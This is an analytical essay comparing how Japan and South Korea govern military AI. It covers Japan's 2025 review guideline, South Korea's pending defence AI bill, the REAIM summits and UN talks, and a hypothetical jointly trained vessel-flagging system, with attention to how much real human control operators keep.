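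Speed makes mistakes harder to catch. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, argued that AI would let forces in East Asia act more quickly and decisively, which would lower the threshold for armed clashes. He also recalled a false alarm in September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile strike. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to assess the report and judged it to be wrong.

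People also make fatal mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it as climbing. Human control of an AI system therefore requires a person who has time and some evidence other than the model's own output. Hinata-Yamaguchi accepts that experts disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the risk of escalation.

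Assigning responsibility is the hardest of these problems for Japan and South Korea. If a jointly trained model led a ship to fire on a fishing boat, blame could fall on the officer who trusted the alert, the engineers who tested the model or the ministry that supplied badly labelled pictures, and these might belong to different governments. After the 2018 radar dispute, the two ministries could not agree on what a single radar had done, and a model trained on both navies' data would raise many more points of disagreement.

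The recent martial law crisis gave South Korea a reason to value soldiers who can refuse orders. Afterwards, its defence ministry set out to give soldiers a legal basis for refusing unlawful orders, according to Financial News' *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화* (2026). A commander who can send a drone instead of a soldier no longer faces the possibility of such a refusal.

Critics want limits set early because they are harder to win once a military depends on a system. A dispute in the United States supports their argument. In February 2026, the Pentagon rejected safeguards that the AI company Anthropic had proposed for its contract, and Anthropic objected. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). By contrast, campaigners in South Korea won a promise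 in 2018 by acting early. More than 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading technical university, over a new AI laboratory it had opened with an arms company. They ended the boycott after KAIST's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control.

These objections apply most to linked sensors and joint weapons research, where the two ministries would be building something before agreeing on what it must never do. They are a weak reason to oppose pooling footage of life rafts, and not a good reason to stop officials from exchanging views, since those discussions could include limits.

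### Japan's 2025 guideline

On 6 June 2025, Nakatani, then defence minister, announced Japan's rules, the Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025). They cover equipment that uses machine learning, from the first concept to the end of development. Nakatani said the ministry wanted to use AI because of new ways of fighting and a rapidly declining population, according to the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025).

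Officials first sort projects by whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive power in the larger system the equipment belongs to. If it does not, the project counts as low-risk, and the office that runs it checks its own work.

All other projects need a legal and policy review before they start. The reviewers, who include legal experts, ask whether the planned weapon could tell military targets from civilians, whether it would avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and whether its users could take precautions right up to the attack. They also check that people would exercise an "appropriate level of human judgment" within a responsible chain of command. The ministry cancels projects that fail the review.

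A project that passes is classified as high-risk, and ministry specialists then review its technology at several stages, such as before design approval, testing and operation. They check whether the operator's role is clear, whether the design discourages operators from relying too much on the AI, whether engineers have tested the AI on data that resemble real operations, and whether it has a safety mechanism in case it malfunctions. They can ask outside experts for advice.

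The guideline rules out weapons that cannot be used lawfully, which Japan's forces could not have anyway, and lethal autonomous weapons that operate "completely without human involvement". The second ban is a matter of policy, and the ministry says it will consider revising it if international discussions change Japan's view.

The word "completely" is open to broad interpretation. Hinata-Yamaguchi notes that the guideline emphasizes keeping a human in or on the loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack, while a person on the loop watches the system act and can stop it, which is a weak safeguard if the system fires within two seconds. The guideline does not set a minimum time for the operator to decide, so the reviewers would have to judge what is appropriate in each case.

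The Japan Times pointed out that officials at Japan's defense ministry screen the projects, which makes objectivity a challenge, and that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much companies disclose about AI they regard as their intellectual property. The ministry decides case by case how to handle projects that had already begun by June 2025. These seem to include the research with the United States on AI for drones, agreed in December 2023.

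The guideline's reviews end when development does. Once equipment is in service, it falls under a broader principle in the ministry's 2024 AI policy, which requires human involvement in the use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Japan's defense ministry releases first AI policy to tackle shrinking population*.

### South Korea's unfinished rules

South Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, passed the National Assembly in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. According to a summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, Article 4 exempts AI developed or used solely for national defence or security, as specified by presidential decree. APC and Jinbonet (2025), an international and a South Korean digital rights group, counted the exemption among the law's most controversial features, along with its failure to prohibit any kind of AI system.

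South Korea was still developing an ethics framework for defence AI in late 2025, according to *A Combat Scenario-Based Model for Quantifying Ethical Decision‑Making in Military AI* (2025), although a study at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses had proposed five principles. Digital Watch's *Defence AI Centre at heart of Korean strategy* reports that a group of about 30 experts has been drafting safety and reliability standards for AI weapons. In August 2026 the science ministry announced national principles for the ethical use of AI, which it expects government agencies, among others, to follow. But the principles are not binding, and experts criticised them for lacking specific standards, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026).

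On 27 January 2026, 33 members of South Korea's National Assembly, from both the ruling party and the largest opposition party, introduced a bill that would create a legal framework for the safe and responsible use of defence AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). In October the defence ministry told the assembly that it wanted the bill to become law by the end of the year, Financial News reported.

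On 6 November the government's national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should generally amend existing laws instead of writing new ones, except in defence and national security, where they will consider a separate law first, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The decision helps the bill, but it also confirms that defence still had no AI law more than four months after the Seoul meeting. Meanwhile, *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) describes the armed forces moving from discussing AI to using it.

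If the bill passes, South Korea's rules could be stronger than Japan's in two respects. An act of parliament is harder for a ministry to change than its own guideline, and South Korea's defence ministry describes the bill as a way to make AI safe and reliable in operation as well as in development.

### Summits, the United Nations and Geneva

South Korea's domestic rules on military AI are unfinished, but it has been active abroad. It and the Netherlands lead a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first took place in The Hague in 2023. Delegates from 90 countries attended the second, in Seoul in September 2024, according to South Korea's Ministry of National Defense's *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024). About 60 countries, including Japan and South Korea but not China, endorsed the resulting non-binding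 document, which calls for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Support had fallen by the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome, and the United States and China did not. News reports named South Korea among the signatories, but their lists were incomplete and did not show whether Japan had signed.

Japan and South Korea have also endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI, which had 58 supporters by December 2024. Its measures include legal reviews, training that warns operators against trusting AI too readily, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is the closest thing the two militaries have to a common set of rules, though it is not binding.

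At the United Nations, both countries voted in December 2023 for an Austrian resolution that asked the secretary-general to report on autonomous weapons. A year later South Korea and the Netherlands sponsored a resolution on military AI more generally, which passed by 159 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against. In its 2025 submission under that resolution, South Korea called for appropriate human judgement and control over the use of force, and for military personnel to be able to understand and trace what an AI system produces.

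Talks on binding rules have moved more slowly. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for them, but they could not agree on a definition. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, expected gridlock and saw the REAIM summits as a way for like-minded countries to get around it.

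At talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

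Neither Japan nor South Korea has clearly committed to a binding treaty in its position documents. Japan's guideline repeats the government's view that lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement "should not be permitted internationally", but does not specify what kind of agreement should forbid them. South Korea's submission supports "international normative frameworks", which could mean a treaty or a voluntary code. In 2023 the two countries joined the United States and four others in proposing draft articles in Geneva, based on the existing laws of war. Both have tended to stay close to the United States on this subject, and if the United States continues to oppose a treaty, both will have a reason not to press for one.

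### A shared system that flags vessels

Suppose the two navies train a model together to flag suspicious vessels in images from patrol aircraft. An operator examines each flag and decides whether to send a ship. Neither government has ruled on such a system, so what follows is an interpretation of their rules.

In Japan, the level of review depends on what the flag is connected to. If it only appears on a screen in an unarmed aircraft, the project is probably low-risk, and the office running it would check its own work. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Responsible AI Application Guideline* (2025), a summary of the rules, gives examples of tasks AI might do, from keeping watch and carrying patients to destroying enemy ground robots. A project for keeping watch would still need the legal and technical reviews if the same flag also passed a vessel's position to a missile battery, because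 the AI's output would then affect a weapon.

South Korea's AI Basic Act would not apply to the model if only the navy used it. If the coast guard also used it for rescues, the model might no longer be solely for defence, and part of the law could apply.

| Version of the system | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Flags vessels on a navy screen | The project office checks its own work | Exempt from the AI Basic Act |
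| The coast guard also uses it | The same, for the defence ministry's part of the work | The AI Basic Act may apply |
| Sends positions to a weapon that an operator fires | Legal review, then technical reviews | Exempt from the AI Basic Act; the defence AI bill might apply if it passes |
| Selects and attacks vessels with no human involvement | Prohibited by ministry policy | Contrary to its position at the UN, but no AI law forbids it |

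Japan and South Korea both want a person to exercise judgement over the use of force, accept that the laws of war apply, and favour thorough testing. They differ in how far they have turned these principles into procedures. Japanese project managers can look up which review comes next in a public document, but South Korea has no public equivalent.

Even a careful operator might have too little time to check each alert. In the earlier invented example, a single sensor produced about 207 alerts, of which 7 were real boats. If they all arrived within an hour, one operator would have about 17 seconds for each. An operator who dismisses 200 false alarms may well dismiss a real boat with them. Requiring an alert from both countries' sensors would cut the number to about 8, if the sensors' false alarms are independent, and leave more than seven minutes for each. It would also mean missing more than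 half the boats. Joint work could therefore strengthen human control in practice, but neither country's rules limit the number of alerts per operator.

Other gaps appear when the system crosses the border. Japan might develop the model as low-risk, and South Korea might later connect it to an armed drone. Japan's export rules could require Seoul to ask for consent to the new use, but that consent would not test the model's safety, and the original project would never have gone through a legal review. Japan might also receive a finished South Korean model, but its guideline mainly covers prototypes that the ministry develops. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, examines the separate questions raised by buying a system. The South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO translated the report.

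The low-risk category also does not account for a danger specific to Japan and South Korea. If an AI system wrongly flagged a South Korean police boat near Dokdo, a Japanese patrol ship could be sent to the scene. This could cause the two governments' worst naval dispute since 2018, even with no weapon involved.

### Whether cooperation can spread good testing

The governments can respond to critics by arguing that cooperation is one of the better ways to make military AI safer. The Decoder reported that Japan's 2024 policy already calls for the defence ministry to consider discussions with other countries' defence agencies about reducing risks. Hinata-Yamaguchi sees the guideline partly as a way to reassure allies and other partners that Japan will manage its AI systems properly, though he does not expect it to solve the problem alone.

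There is some evidence that testing methods spread between militaries. An appendix to Japan's guideline shows how project offices could use a toolkit published by the US Department of Defense. The toolkit includes a nine-question survey of how much operators trust a system, and software that detects when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. The software could, for example, warn a Japanese crew that a model trained off Yokosuka was operating in conditions its training data didn't cover. Most of the tools are open-source, so South Korean engineers could run the same checks without receiving anything secret from Japan.

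South Korea's submission to the UN supports rigorous testing and national oversight, so its officials would have little reason to object to comparing methods. They could use Japan's guideline as a draft for their own and correct its weaknesses, for instance by adding reviewers from outside the ministry.

This reply persuasively describes what the talks could do, but it is a weaker defence of the talks so far, because neither ministry has disclosed whether officials discussed testing or human control. Cooperation can also spread poor practice if the partner with stricter rules relaxes them to keep a project going. The ministries could reduce that risk by agreeing in writing that the stricter country's review applies to any shared model, and that each new use, including any connection to a weapon, requires a new review. They could try out this rule on a model for finding life rafts, where a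 mistake would lead to a wasted search rather than an attack on the wrong boat.
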